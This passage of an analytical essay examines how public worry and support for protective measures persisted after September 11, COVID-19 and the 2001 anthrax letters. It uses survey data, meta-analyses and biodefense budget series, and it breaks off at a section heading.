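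Bin Laden's death should have helped to show whether fear persisted because the enemy was well known or because the movement was foreign, since it removed the best-known enemy but left the movement as foreign as before. The day after the announcement, 62% of Americans thought further terrorism was likely in the next several weeks, presumably because they expected revenge. By August 2011 the figure was 38%, about the same as the 39% recorded in November 2009. The share who were worried about terrorism was 36%, compared with 42% in January 2010, shortly after the failed bombing of a flight to Detroit. If his death reassured people, it did so only slightly.

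Recent polls are a problem for the foreign-enemy explanation. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,167 people in late August 2026, 61% saw domestic extremists as the bigger threat and 34% chose foreign ones, according to Fox 29's *Poll finds Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign threats* (2026). Gallup's question doesn't specify who the terrorists are, so the share of people who are worried can stay the same even if they feared al-Qaeda in 2002 and fear political gunmen in 2026.

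Lack of confidence in the government's protection doesn't explain much either. In Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026), 55% of Americans have confidence in the government's ability to protect people from terrorism, down from 88% just after the attacks. That confidence now depends heavily on who is president, and 78% of Republicans have it compared with 29% of Democrats. If lack of confidence caused worry, Democrats should be much more worried than Republicans, but in the same poll 36% of Democrats were worried, compared with 40% of Republicans.

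Age may matter more. In August 2026, 28% of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 36% of those aged 30 to 64 and 44% of those aged 65 or over. Nobody in the youngest group was older than five on September 11, and their 28% is close to the 24% recorded in April 2000. The lasting increase may therefore be mainly among people who remember the attacks. If so, it will shrink as they die. But older people may also have been more worried than younger ones before 2001, and the sample of adults under 30 is small. Memory is also not the only influence, since 54% of Hispanic adults were worried, compared with 31% of White adults.

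### Whether the fear was reasonable

Mueller and Stewart think the fear was far out of proportion to the risk. In the decade and a half after September 11, Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States, so an American's yearly chance of dying that way was about one in 50 million. For all terrorism over the last half-century, including September 11, the yearly chance was one in 4 million, compared with one in 8,200 for a car crash. Americans were about as worried about terrorism as about violent crime or gun violence, although they were some 200 times more likely to die by homicide than by terrorism.

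People answering Gallup were thinking of their families, and perhaps of more than one year, but this explains little of the gap between their fear and the actual risk. If each person's annual chance of being killed by terrorism is one in 50 million, a family of ten has about a 1-in-500,000 chance of losing a member that way in ten years.

The main reply is that attacks elsewhere showed the danger was real. Bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 and 52 on London's public transport in 2005, and gunmen and bombers killed 130 in Paris in 2015. On this view, Americans had good reason to think that a movement able to do this in Europe might do the same in America. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the official inquiry into September 11, argued in 2014 that the danger was "undiminished" and that Americans were growing complacent.

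Mueller and Stewart answer that neither al-Qaeda nor the Islamic State had carried out a large attack in the United States since 2001, and that most of the plotters police arrested there were amateurs. They also point to the ten years between the London and Paris attacks, when they count no attack in the developed world that killed as many as 25 people. (They overlook Norway, where a far-right terrorist killed 77 in 2011.) If foreign attacks had kept worry up, it should have fallen during that decade. It fell a little, from 47% in July 2005 to 36% in August 2011, but no lower than in late 2001.

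A stronger defence is that small attacks are weak evidence about the chance of an enormous one. Years without one are also weak evidence, as they were for reactor accidents. Suppose somebody concluded after September 11 that attacks on that scale would come about once every ten years, and was as confident as if they had seen two in 20 years. After 25 years without another, the formula used earlier for reactors gives 2/(20 + 25), or about one every 22 years. In 2026 they could therefore still reasonably expect another such attack, but should think it less than half as likely in any given year as they did in 2001. Worry has hardly fallen since the end of 2001, so this defence justifies it better in the first decade than in the third.

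The low death toll also does not prove that there was little to fear, because the United States spent more than a trillion dollars on domestic security over those years, and some of the plots that failed might have succeeded without that spending. Mueller and Stewart would say that the plots failed mainly because the plotters were incompetent. Neither side can show how many people would have died with less security.

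Some of the disagreement goes away if "worried" means something mild, because being uneasy about a one-in-50-million risk does a person very little harm. Only 11% of Americans were very worried in August 2026, down from a peak of 24% but up from 4% in April 2000. CBS News' *25 years after 9/11, most see a changed country* (2026) reports that few people feel personally in danger from terrorism, but many feel "somewhat uneasy".

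Fear of terrorism can cost a government a great deal of money. Since neither speeches nor spending seems to reduce the fear, Mueller and Stewart think officials should spend money where it saves the most lives rather than try to calm the public.

### Driving instead of flying

Fear of terrorism can also lead to deaths, because people who drive instead of flying take on a larger risk of dying. In the days after the attacks, 43% of Americans told Gallup that they were less willing to fly. The share fell to 33% by March 2002 and 24% by July 2011. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch to driving caused about 1,500 extra deaths on American roads in the year after the attacks. Mueller and Stewart estimated that it caused hundreds of deaths over the three or more years that air travel took to recover.

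Researchers disagree about the cause as well as the number. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su, Tran and colleagues, 2009) found that fatal accidents increased mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, and attributed the increase more to stressed or impaired driving than to extra miles. Every estimate also depends on a guess about how many people would have died anyway. About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time, so 1,500 extra deaths is less than 4% of the total. If the forecast for a normal year was too low by that much, there were no extra deaths. Some travellers also avoided planes because of longer queues or a weak economy, so any deaths among them on the road were not a result of fear.

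### Which security measures kept their support

Worry about terrorism levelled off within months, but willingness to give up liberty for security kept falling. Gallup asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism, even if they violated people's basic civil liberties, or only steps that did not violate them.

| | Early 2002 | September 2002 | August 2011 | June 2015 |
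|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about becoming a victim | 35% | 38% | 36% | 49% |
| Would take all steps, even if they violate liberties | 47% | 33% | 25% | 30% |

Between early 2002 and 2011, support for taking all steps against terrorism fell by 22 points while worry hardly changed. When the Islamic State pushed worry up by 13 points, support recovered only 5 points. Terrorism researchers often cite Davis and Silver (2004) for the finding that threat makes people value security over civil liberties. Gallup's figures don't contradict this, because frightened people may always be more willing than calm ones to give up liberties for security. But the figures suggest that people became less willing to do so at the same level of worry, so a politician who predicted support for strong measures from worry alone would have been badly wrong by 2011.

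Some of the recovery by 2015 may have come from a fading reaction to Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor who revealed in June 2013 how much data the National Security Agency was collecting. Mueller and Stewart report that opinion on two other poll questions then moved towards privacy for about a year, and moved back after the rise of the Islamic State.

Americans never supported all security measures equally. In July 2005, two weeks after the London bombings, Gallup read people a list of possible new measures.

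| Measure | In favour |
|---|---|
| Airport-style security on subways, buses and trains | 78% |
| A compulsory national identity card | 66% |
| Random identity checks on the street | 48% |
| Government searches of library records | 37% |
| Imprisoning citizens suspected of terrorism for years without trial | 21% |
| Police entering homes at any time without a warrant | 6% |

People supported measures less the more they intruded on private life, even though a major attack had happened only weeks earlier and fear was still fresh.

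The same ordering appears in 2026 polls. About 71% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the tighter airport security introduced after September 11 had been worth the disruption to travellers. By contrast, The Standard's *25 years after 9/11, Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant. Only 23% supported handing airport security from the government to private contractors, and 48% were against. In 2001, CBS News also found majorities in favour of a larger federal role, so opinion on this has been fairly consistent for 25 years.

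The parties agree about airport screening even though they differ so much in their confidence in the government. This may be because screening treats every passenger alike and people can see it happen, whereas they can't see surveillance or check whom it targets. The pollsters didn't ask for reasons, so this is a guess.

People also support the measures without being convinced that they have made the country safer. In 2021, 49% of Americans thought the country was safer from terrorism than before September 11, down from 64% ten years earlier (Sinozich, *20 years after 9/11 attacks, just half call US more secure*, 2021). In August 2026, 32% thought it was safer, 29% less safe and 36% about the same (Ipsos, *Americans believe the 9/11 attacks had major impact across the world*, 2026). Some or all of the drop from 49% to 32% is probably not a real change in opinion, because Ipsos asked only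 about foreign attacks and more than a third of its respondents chose "about the same". Still, fewer than half of respondents in each poll thought the country had become safer. Some people may support the screening because they believe the country would be even less safe without it, and others may simply be used to it.

In 2009, 83% of respondents said the country still needed its post-September 11 security measures. The question asked about all the measures together, so someone thinking of airport screening could say yes and still object to the government reading their email. The figure is therefore better evidence of support for visible screening than for everything the government did after 2001.

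### Hundreds of studies of terrorism and political attitudes

Gallup's series covers one country and one extraordinary attack. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2023) pooled 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. Most manuscripts reported several estimates, seven on average, so Godefroidt used a multilevel model, as Latré and colleagues did for countries after Fukushima.

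Exposure to terrorism was correlated with more hostility towards outgroups such as immigrants and Muslims (0.126), more conservative attitudes, including support for tough security policies (0.131), and more support for the nation and its leaders (0.090). Godefroidt describes these correlations as small, and a correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2% of the variation in people's attitudes. But small correlations can matter in politics. If half of a sample had been exposed to an attack and half of the whole sample backed a tough policy, a correlation of 0.13 would mean about 56.5% support among the exposed people and 43.5% among the rest, a gap large enough to decide most votes.

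The true effect of an attack is probably smaller than that. The correlations were stronger in studies that surveyed people only once, and some of those studies measured how threatened people felt, not whether an attack took place. Someone who already dislikes immigrants may feel more threatened by terrorism for that reason, and the correlation would then overstate the effect of terrorism. Effects were also larger for Islamist attacks and in studies from the United States or Israel. Godefroidt found that much of the support for leaders came from Americans rallying to President Bush after September 11. Very few studies covered non-Western countries or attacks by non-Muslims, so the averages may not hold there.

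Publication bias could inflate the averages further. Godefroidt searched for unpublished studies and put out a public call for them, which helps but can't recover results that nobody wrote up. Frese's collection of unexpected-event estimates showed signs of missing null results. Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing a whole set of attacks and reporting every result. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) did this in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* and concluded that much of the European evidence for people rallying behind their institutions came from outliers such as the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. Satisfaction with the French government rose by about a point after that attack, but this is therefore a poor forecast of what would follow the next one.

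## How concern behaved during and after COVID-19

COVID-19 came in waves for more than two years, and each wave gave people a new reason to worry. Concern therefore peaked several times, and there is no obvious date from which to measure its half-life. The September 11 attacks took one morning, so researchers could measure how worry faded from then on.

A long disaster also gives people time to learn about the risk. Suppose somebody guesses in March 2020 that the virus kills one in 20 people who catch it, and is as confident as if they had seen one death in 20 cases. If 60 people they know then catch it and recover, their estimate should fall to 1/(20 + 60), or one in 80. However, a student whose friends all recover has learned little about the danger to a grandparent.

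Measures against COVID-19 also disrupted daily life immediately. After a reactor accident, stricter rules cost the plant's owner money, but most people never notice them. In spring 2020, governments closed schools, shops and offices within weeks, so people's answers about the danger of the virus could also reflect their opinion of the closures. A restaurant owner, for example, had a motive to believe that the virus was mild.

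### How closely worry followed the danger

Between January 2020 and April 2022, Britain's health department ran 73 online surveys that included the question "overall, how worried are you about Coronavirus?" *The changing nature of worry about COVID-19 among the English public* (Rubin, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared about 127,000 answers from people in England with the numbers of infections and deaths.

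Worry was low while the outbreak was mostly abroad. It rose steeply in mid-March 2020, as British deaths went from three to more than 100 in about two weeks. It peaked in April, when 64.7% of people were very or extremely worried. Worry fell after the first lockdown began, rose again with the second wave in the winter of 2020–21, and fell again under new restrictions. The Omicron variant caused a very large increase in infections the following winter, but worry rose only slightly.

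Worry followed the danger, but less closely each time. Rubin and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may have worried less because vaccines and earlier infections had made the virus less dangerous to them, or they may have become used to the danger.

Two results favour adaptation over habituation. People with illnesses that made COVID-19 more dangerous, whose own risk had not changed much, were almost as worried in the winter of 2020–21 as in March 2020, which is hard to explain if everyone had become habituated. People aged 60 and over, who were among the first to get the vaccine, became less worried than younger people from spring 2021.

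Adaptation is a weaker explanation for the rest of the public. Vaccination had only just begun that winter, and the second wave killed more people in Britain than the first, yet people were less worried than in April 2020. Some believed they were already immune, and others may have learned that most people recover. But some had probably just got used to the virus. The surveys can't separate these explanations because infections, news coverage and government rules were all changing at once.

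Government messages seem to have mattered little. Two advertising campaigns with frightening pictures of patients and medical staff had no noticeable effect on worry, and people who approved of the government's measures were about as worried as people who didn't. Worry fell after each lockdown, which may have been because the restrictions reassured people or because people saw infections falling.

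In China, too, fear depended on local danger, according to *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change*. After the first outbreak, people in and around Wuhan were more afraid than people elsewhere in China. Average fear fell from 2.7 to 2.4 on a five-point scale once China had controlled that outbreak, even though the virus was spreading around the world.

Milder concern lasted longer than strong worry. *Evolving concerns* followed a group of people in the UK and invited them to describe their main concerns about COVID-19 in their own words. At the start, 75.3% did so, and two years later 65.8% did. But the number of respondents had dropped from 11,113 to 3,827, and those who stayed may have been more concerned than those who left.

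### Whether people grew tired of taking precautions

Pandemic fatigue, the idea that people gradually lose the motivation to follow health advice, influenced policy from the start. *Pandemic fatigue?* (BMJ, 2021), by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury, describes how people in Britain used the idea to argue for delaying restrictions in March 2020 and relaxing them at Christmas.

In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) tested whether people became less careful during 2020. They used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and adjusted for changes in how strict the rules were. A negative number in the table means that, after this adjustment, people took a precaution less often than in the first month, as measured on a five-point scale.

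| Precaution | Change after 5–6 months | Change after 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People kept their distance less as the months passed, then slightly more again, but they wore masks more and more. If they had been tired of the pandemic as a whole, they would presumably have given up masks too. Masks had been scarce at first, which explains some of the rise. They are also cheap and easy to get used to, whereas each month without seeing friends may be harder than the last.

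Petherick and colleagues considered several other reasons for the decline in distancing. If people had stopped because they couldn't afford to stay at home, the decline should have been largest in poor countries. Location data from mobile phones in 124 countries showed the opposite. After five to six months, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by 21 percentage points in high-income countries and by 15 in low-income ones. (People in the poorest countries had cut their visits less to begin with, so they had less to reverse.)

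People may also have distanced less because they thought the virus had become less dangerous. When the researchers allowed for the weather, internet searches about COVID and the trend in deaths, the fall in self-reported distancing shrank only from 15% to 12%. That counts against a drop in perceived risk as the main cause, but national death figures are a crude substitute for asking people how dangerous they thought the virus was. The researchers also lacked good data on enforcement, and they suspect several causes.

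Distancing declined less in countries where more people say most others can be trusted, while confidence in institutions such as the government and courts had little effect. A likely reason is that staying at home does little to stop an epidemic unless others do the same.

Critics doubted that fatigue was happening. Michie, West and Harvey (2020), in *The concept of "fatigue" in tackling covid-19*, saw no decline in UK compliance that could be interpreted as fatigue. Reicher and Drury reported that about 90% or more of people were still keeping their distance, wearing masks and following hygiene advice most of the time. They thought people underestimated compliance because of the availability heuristic: a house party is more memorable and newsworthy than a family watching television.

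These findings conflict less than they seem to. People's distancing averaged 4.24 out of 5 in the first month, so a 15% fall would leave it at about 3.6. Someone who went from avoiding every gathering to avoiding most of them would count as less careful in the international study but could still count as following the rules most of the time. People may also have overstated how careful they were. The phone data show that they had reversed almost half of their initial cut in visits to shops and leisure venues, again after allowing for the rules.

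Self-isolation is Reicher and Drury's best example of low compliance that fatigue doesn't explain. Only about 18% of people in the UK who had the virus, or had been in contact with someone who did, isolated fully. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to isolate than the richest, but just as willing to. Reicher and Drury conclude that the poorest lacked money and space, not motivation. They say that as many as 95% isolated in New York, where the city provided money, hotel rooms and pet care. Part of their evidence for this is a private communication from one of the mayor's advisers.

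Researchers later measured fatigue directly. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* used surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those who felt more weary and demotivated reported taking fewer precautions. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel demotivated also weakened their intention to follow health advice. These results are good evidence that pandemic fatigue exists, but not that it caused most of the decline in distancing in 2020. They also suggest that precautions are an unreliable measure of concern, because a tired person may take fewer while worrying just as much.

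### How American concern divided by party

In March 2020, the share of Americans who saw the coronavirus as a major threat to the health of the US population rose from 47% to 66% in about a week, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned*. The rise was 19 points in both parties, so the gap between them did not narrow. Their behaviour also differed from the start. In mid-March, 32% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans told Gallup they were avoiding small gatherings.

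The next table shows answers to the same threat question in Pew Research Center's surveys. The Jerusalem Post reported the overall figure for May 2022, and The Hill reported the one for early 2024. The party figures, which include independents who lean towards a party, come mainly from Pew Research Center (2024).

| Date | Saw a major threat | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 67% | about 40 points |
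| May 2022 | 41% | 37 points |
| Early 2024 | 20% | 16 points |
| October 2024 | about 20% | 16 points |

Perceived risk fell 26 points in the 22 months to May 2022 and another 21 points in about the next 21 months. The decline slowed less than it would have with a constant half-life, which would have left the share at 26% or more in early 2024, even if it was heading to zero. The most likely reason for the continued fast decline is that the danger was also falling, as vaccines and infections gave more people immunity. Forgetting can't explain much of the decline, because the virus was still in the news.

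The gap between the parties narrowed partly for arithmetic reasons, because two groups can't be 40 points apart when few people in either are concerned. Comparing odds avoids this problem. If the parties are about the same size, the figures for May 2022 imply that roughly 60% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans saw COVID-19 as a major threat, which makes the odds for Democrats about five times those for Republicans. In October 2024, Pew Research Center found that 29% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans did, which makes the odds for Democrats less than three times as high. The parties had moved closer together by this measure too, though they still disagreed.

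The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *US Concern about COVID-19 Decreasing, but Partisan Divides Persist* reports that concern has fallen by more than 30 points since August 2021 among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The level of concern still differed by party.

Business Insider reports that Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to see disease outbreaks as a threat in 2014, 2016 and March 2020. At least at first, they disagreed about this virus, and probably about the closures and politicians associated with it, rather than about epidemics in general. According to Pew Research Center, the parties were already moving apart, and trust in institutions was already falling, before the virus arrived. *5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports that in October 2024, 72% of Americans said the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together.

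### What remained by 2025

People can think COVID-19 is no longer dangerous and still expect another epidemic, so a question about infectious diseases in general measures any lasting change in concern better than a question about COVID-19.

The share of Americans who called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to their country rose from 52% in 2014 to 79% in March 2020, according to Pew Research Center (2020). The government declared a national emergency on March 13, in the middle of the 2020 survey, so the survey can serve as a small unexpected-event study. VOA reports that the figure was 73% before the declaration and 84% afterwards. With about 1,000 respondents, a difference of 11 points is larger than chance would normally produce. But deaths were rising and schools were closing in the same days, so the declaration may have had little to do with the increase.

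By 2025, the rise in American concern had apparently disappeared. *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) found that majorities in 16 of 25 countries still saw infectious diseases as a major threat, but the United States was not one of them. At most about half of Americans held this view, no more than in 2014.

This comparison is hard to interpret because Americans answered the 2014 baseline survey during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The 52% was therefore probably higher than normal, just as worry about terrorism was after the Oklahoma City bombing. If concern about disease is usually nearer 40%, the comparison could hide a lasting shift of several points. Pew has also moved its American surveys from telephone to web since 2020, which makes the results harder to compare.

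In Germany, concern about infectious disease stayed high while the pandemic continued, then fell. The share of people who saw it as a major threat was 55% in 2020, 49% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. A researcher who stopped measuring in 2022 would have found that nearly all of the concern had lasted. For a disaster that lasts years, it is better to measure the half-life of concern from when the danger recedes than from the first peak.

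Concern fell between 2022 and 2025 in nearly all the high-income countries surveyed, where a median of 53% now see a major threat. The median in nine middle-income countries is 85%. People there may have less confidence in their hospitals or more experience of other epidemics, but Poushter and colleagues didn't ask for reasons.

### Support for prevention and for the measures governments used

In Research!America's *How important is it for the federal government to fund research* (2025), 65% of Americans called federal funding for infectious disease research very important, and another 26% called it somewhat important. These figures probably overstate support, because the question didn't mention the cost or competing uses for the money. There is also no pre-pandemic figure to compare them with.

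Still, 91% is far more than the share of Americans who saw COVID-19, or infectious disease in general, as a major threat. *Credible Threat* found that people who saw a greater threat from pandemic coronavirus were more in favour of government spending on research to reduce it, even after allowing for their politics. So the fall in perceived risk may have weakened support somewhat, but it hasn't removed it.

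Support for vaccination is harder to judge from what people do. Pew Research Center (2025) notes that fewer than half of American adults planned to get an updated COVID-19 vaccine in autumn 2024, although people had queued for the first doses. Some people had turned against the vaccine, and Republicans and Democrats remained far apart on it. But 63% of adults believed they had already had the virus, and a healthy person who has recovered may skip a booster without objecting to vaccines.

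Restrictions on daily life had broad support for longer than many politicians expected. In January 2021, almost a year into the pandemic, 85% of the British public backed a new lockdown and 77% thought it should have started sooner, according to polls that Reicher and Drury cite. However, *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a British study in which people continued to support every measure during the first year, but less strongly. American support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020, then stayed stable until November.

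The same review describes a German experiment in which lengthening a lockdown reduced support for it much more than tightening it did. A Spanish survey also found that people were less willing to stay at home the longer the proposed period was. These results suggest that emergency powers lose support mainly because of how long they last, so a government that expects to need them again has a reason to set an end date and keep to it.

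People's views of protection after COVID-19 therefore depend on the kind of protection, as they did after September 11. Funding a laboratory places almost no burden on the average voter, whereas a lockdown can deprive people of income and separate them from their family for months. The surveys lack a pre-pandemic baseline, so they can't show whether the pandemic raised support for prevention. But they show that people can tire of restrictions, or refuse another vaccine, without rejecting prevention in general.

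### Whether one catastrophe crowds out worry about others

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry about only so much at once. If that is right, a pandemic should make them worry less about everything else. Psychologists first used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Some evidence came from the 2008 recession, when people seemed to become more doubtful about climate change.

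COVID-19 was a good test of whether a new worry reduces concern about climate change, because it was a huge worry that had nothing to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed people in the UK in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

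The researchers also asked which of the two was the bigger threat to the future.

| Threat to | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The UK | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

The study surveyed a panel of 1,858 people, enough to detect very small changes, so it probably didn't miss a large one. But other events between the two surveys, including the youth climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, could have offset the pandemic's effect. This is less likely because people who had heard about these events did not change their views noticeably more than people who hadn't. A more serious limitation is that the study measured how real and serious people thought climate change was, which is closer to perceived risk than to worry.

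Attention to climate change fell during the pandemic. The share of British tweets with a known location that contained the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports that web searches about environmental issues reached new lows that summer. Those searches had reached their highest level in years the previous September, after a speech by the activist Greta Thunberg, so some decline was likely even without the pandemic.

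In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used data from the United States, Italy and China to separate worry from attention more directly. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other, only partly because they saw the two as related. The researchers conclude that attention is limited but find little evidence that worry is. One of them, Elke Weber, had helped to develop the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

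*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed on whether worry about climate change falls during other crises. It cites studies in which worry fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, but some of its evidence for a decline comes from online discussions and media use, which are better measures of attention than of worry.

The difference between attention and worry also helps explain why terrorism stopped ranking among the country's most important problems after 2001, even though people remained as worried about it. Campaigners may therefore keep the public's support after losing its attention, but politicians will hear less about that support.

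Americans remained concerned about other catastrophes when the virus arrived. In March 2020, 73% called terrorism a major threat, and the same share said this about the spread of nuclear weapons. Worry about terrorism fell between 2019 and 2021 in Gallup's surveys. The defeat of the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria explains this fall better than the pandemic does, because worry displaced by the pandemic should have returned afterwards, and by August 2026 it had not.

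Climate change was already familiar to most people in 2020, and worry about familiar threats may be the hardest to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for many people since the recession. Worry about human extinction from a new technology could be less stable, because fewer people have had years to form a view of it. It could also have risen, if living through one catastrophe made others easier to imagine. The evidence on climate change doesn't show which of these is more likely.

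## How the anthrax letters created a biodefense budget and what became of it

Support for prevention is hard to compare before and after COVID-19, but budgets are easier to follow because Congress sets them every year. One well-documented example is American spending on biodefense, which means protection against biological attack and, in wider definitions, natural epidemics.

That spending grew out of a small attack that killed five people. Weeks after September 11, 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that often kills people who inhale the spores. The first three to die were two Washington postal workers and a Florida photo editor, according to American City & County's *Poll shows Americans not overwrought over anthrax*.

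### Worry and precautions in the first weeks

Blendon, Benson and colleagues surveyed 1,015 Americans in late October for *Public Response to the Anthrax Threats* (2001), and a new sample of about the same size five weeks later for *The Impact of Anthrax Incidents in Three Metropolitan Areas* (2001).

| | October 24–28 | November 29–December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about catching anthrax from their mail | 25% | 24% |
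| Thought they or their immediate family were likely to catch it within a year | 14% | 9% |
| Thought they would probably survive inhaled anthrax if treated | 78% | 57% |
| Kept emergency food, water or clothing | 25% | 24% |
| Had obtained antibiotics | 5% | 4% |

People came to think anthrax was less likely to reach them but more likely to kill them if it did. Two more people had died between the surveys, which may explain why so many lost confidence in treatment. The two changes in belief could also have offset each other, leaving worry unchanged. By contrast, worry about terrorism in general had fallen that October, while its perceived risk stayed the same.

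In the October survey, 57% of people had taken at least one precaution, most often when opening mail, but only 13% had taken three or more of the twelve listed. An ABC News poll the same month found more concern about anthrax, but it also asked about relatives and close friends. Just under half of its respondents were concerned, down from 54% a week earlier.

Worry was higher near the contaminated mail. Around Trenton, New Jersey, 39% of people were worried, and 58% had gone without mail for a time. Worry seemed higher still in postal workers' households, at 56% in the October survey, but only about 30 respondents lived in one, so the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

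Neither survey has a baseline from before the letters, and five weeks is too short to measure a half-life. But demand for protection had not faded by spring. In December, 51% of Americans said they would take a smallpox vaccine as a precaution against an attack, despite possible side effects, and 60% said so when Blendon and colleagues asked a similar question in May 2002.

### Fourteen years of spending

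Congress passed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill while the letters were still in the news, and the president signed it on January 10, 2002, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. About $1.1 billion of it was for state and local health systems. KFF Health News' *Bush Budget Includes $6B for Bioterror Defense in 2003* reports that the government planned to release $200 million first and withhold most of the rest until states submitted detailed plans. The White House (2002) promised a stockpile with enough antibiotics for 20 million people by the end of that fiscal year.

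Two long-running counts of federal biodefense funding make it possible to check the common story that the money surged after the letters and collapsed once people lost interest. Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* continues an annual series, once called "Billions for Biodefense", that covers civilian programmes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* covers more of the military's spending and gives separate figures for the earliest years. The Center's 2008 figure in the table comes from its *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008).

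The years are fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2002 began just before the first anthrax death. Amounts are in billions of dollars and exclude Project BioShield, a large fund for buying drugs and vaccines. The figures in 2014 dollars are adjusted using consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Arms control center | In 2014 dollars | Sell and Watson | In 2014 dollars |
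|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 1.8 | | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 6.5 | | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 7.2 | | |
| 2004 | 6.3 | 7.9 | | |
| 2005 | 7.0 | 8.5 | | |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 2008 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 2009 | | | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 2010 | | | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | | | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 2012 | | | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2013 (estimate) | | | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 2014 (request) | | | 6.4 | 6.4 |

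Biodefense spending surged after the anthrax letters and did not collapse afterward. FAS's *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* describes it as fairly steady since 2002, at between $5 billion and $7 billion a year, not counting Project BioShield. That remained true through 2013, without adjusting for inflation.

Somewhat less of the increase lasted after adjusting for inflation. If we treat the budget like a poll series, with 2001 as the baseline and 2005 as the peak, the initial rise was $6.7 billion in 2014 dollars. The arms control center's count would have reached about $6.5 billion in 2012 if it had kept falling after 2007 at the same rate as Sell and Watson's. The lasting increase would then be $4.7 billion, or 70% of the initial rise. The share is closer to three-quarters without a one-time payment of $503 million to the Postal Service, which raised the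 2005 peak.

### How the definition changes the curve

Four counts of biodefense spending in 2007 range from $0.6 billion to $8 billion. *Avoiding the Plague*, a study by the defence think tank CSBA, gives the highest, which is some 330% above spending before September 11, after inflation. The arms control center counted $6.2 billion. Sell and Watson counted $5.5 billion, or $0.6 billion when they included only programmes whose sole purpose is defence against deliberate biological attack, such as BioWatch, a network of air samplers.

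Most of the biodefense money has always had more than one use. In the president's 2014 budget request, Sell and Watson counted $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense, including BioShield, and 88% of it would go to programmes that also had other goals, such as research on how infections cause disease. The total was $0.8 billion higher than the year before, mainly because the government wanted to build a laboratory for animal diseases. Congress often changes such requests.

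Between 2006 and 2013, biodefense funding barely changed in current dollars by Sell and Watson's full count, but it fell 23% if only the single-purpose programmes are counted.

BioShield also distorts comparisons between years, because Congress provided money for several years at once and budget tables show it in the year when it became available. With BioShield included, spending appears to fall by 31% between 2009 and 2010, from $8.2 billion to $5.7 billion. Without it, the fall is 6%. BioShield was still spending its 2009 money, but the larger fall could be mistaken for a loss of political interest.

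Later researchers changed the categories again. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that the government would spend $12.9 billion on "health security" in 2017, of which around 13%, or about $1.7 billion, was for biosecurity. That is about three-quarters less than the $6.69 billion for biodefense in 2014, but part of the difference comes from the new categories. More than half of the $12.9 billion was for programmes that deal with many hazards, and the older series would have counted some of those as biodefense.

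The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* now uses an even wider definition, which includes natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, and threats to animals, plants and the environment. A biodefense total that counted only bioterrorism programmes in 2001 but everything in this definition today would show growth even if every programme had stayed the same size.

### The grants that shrank

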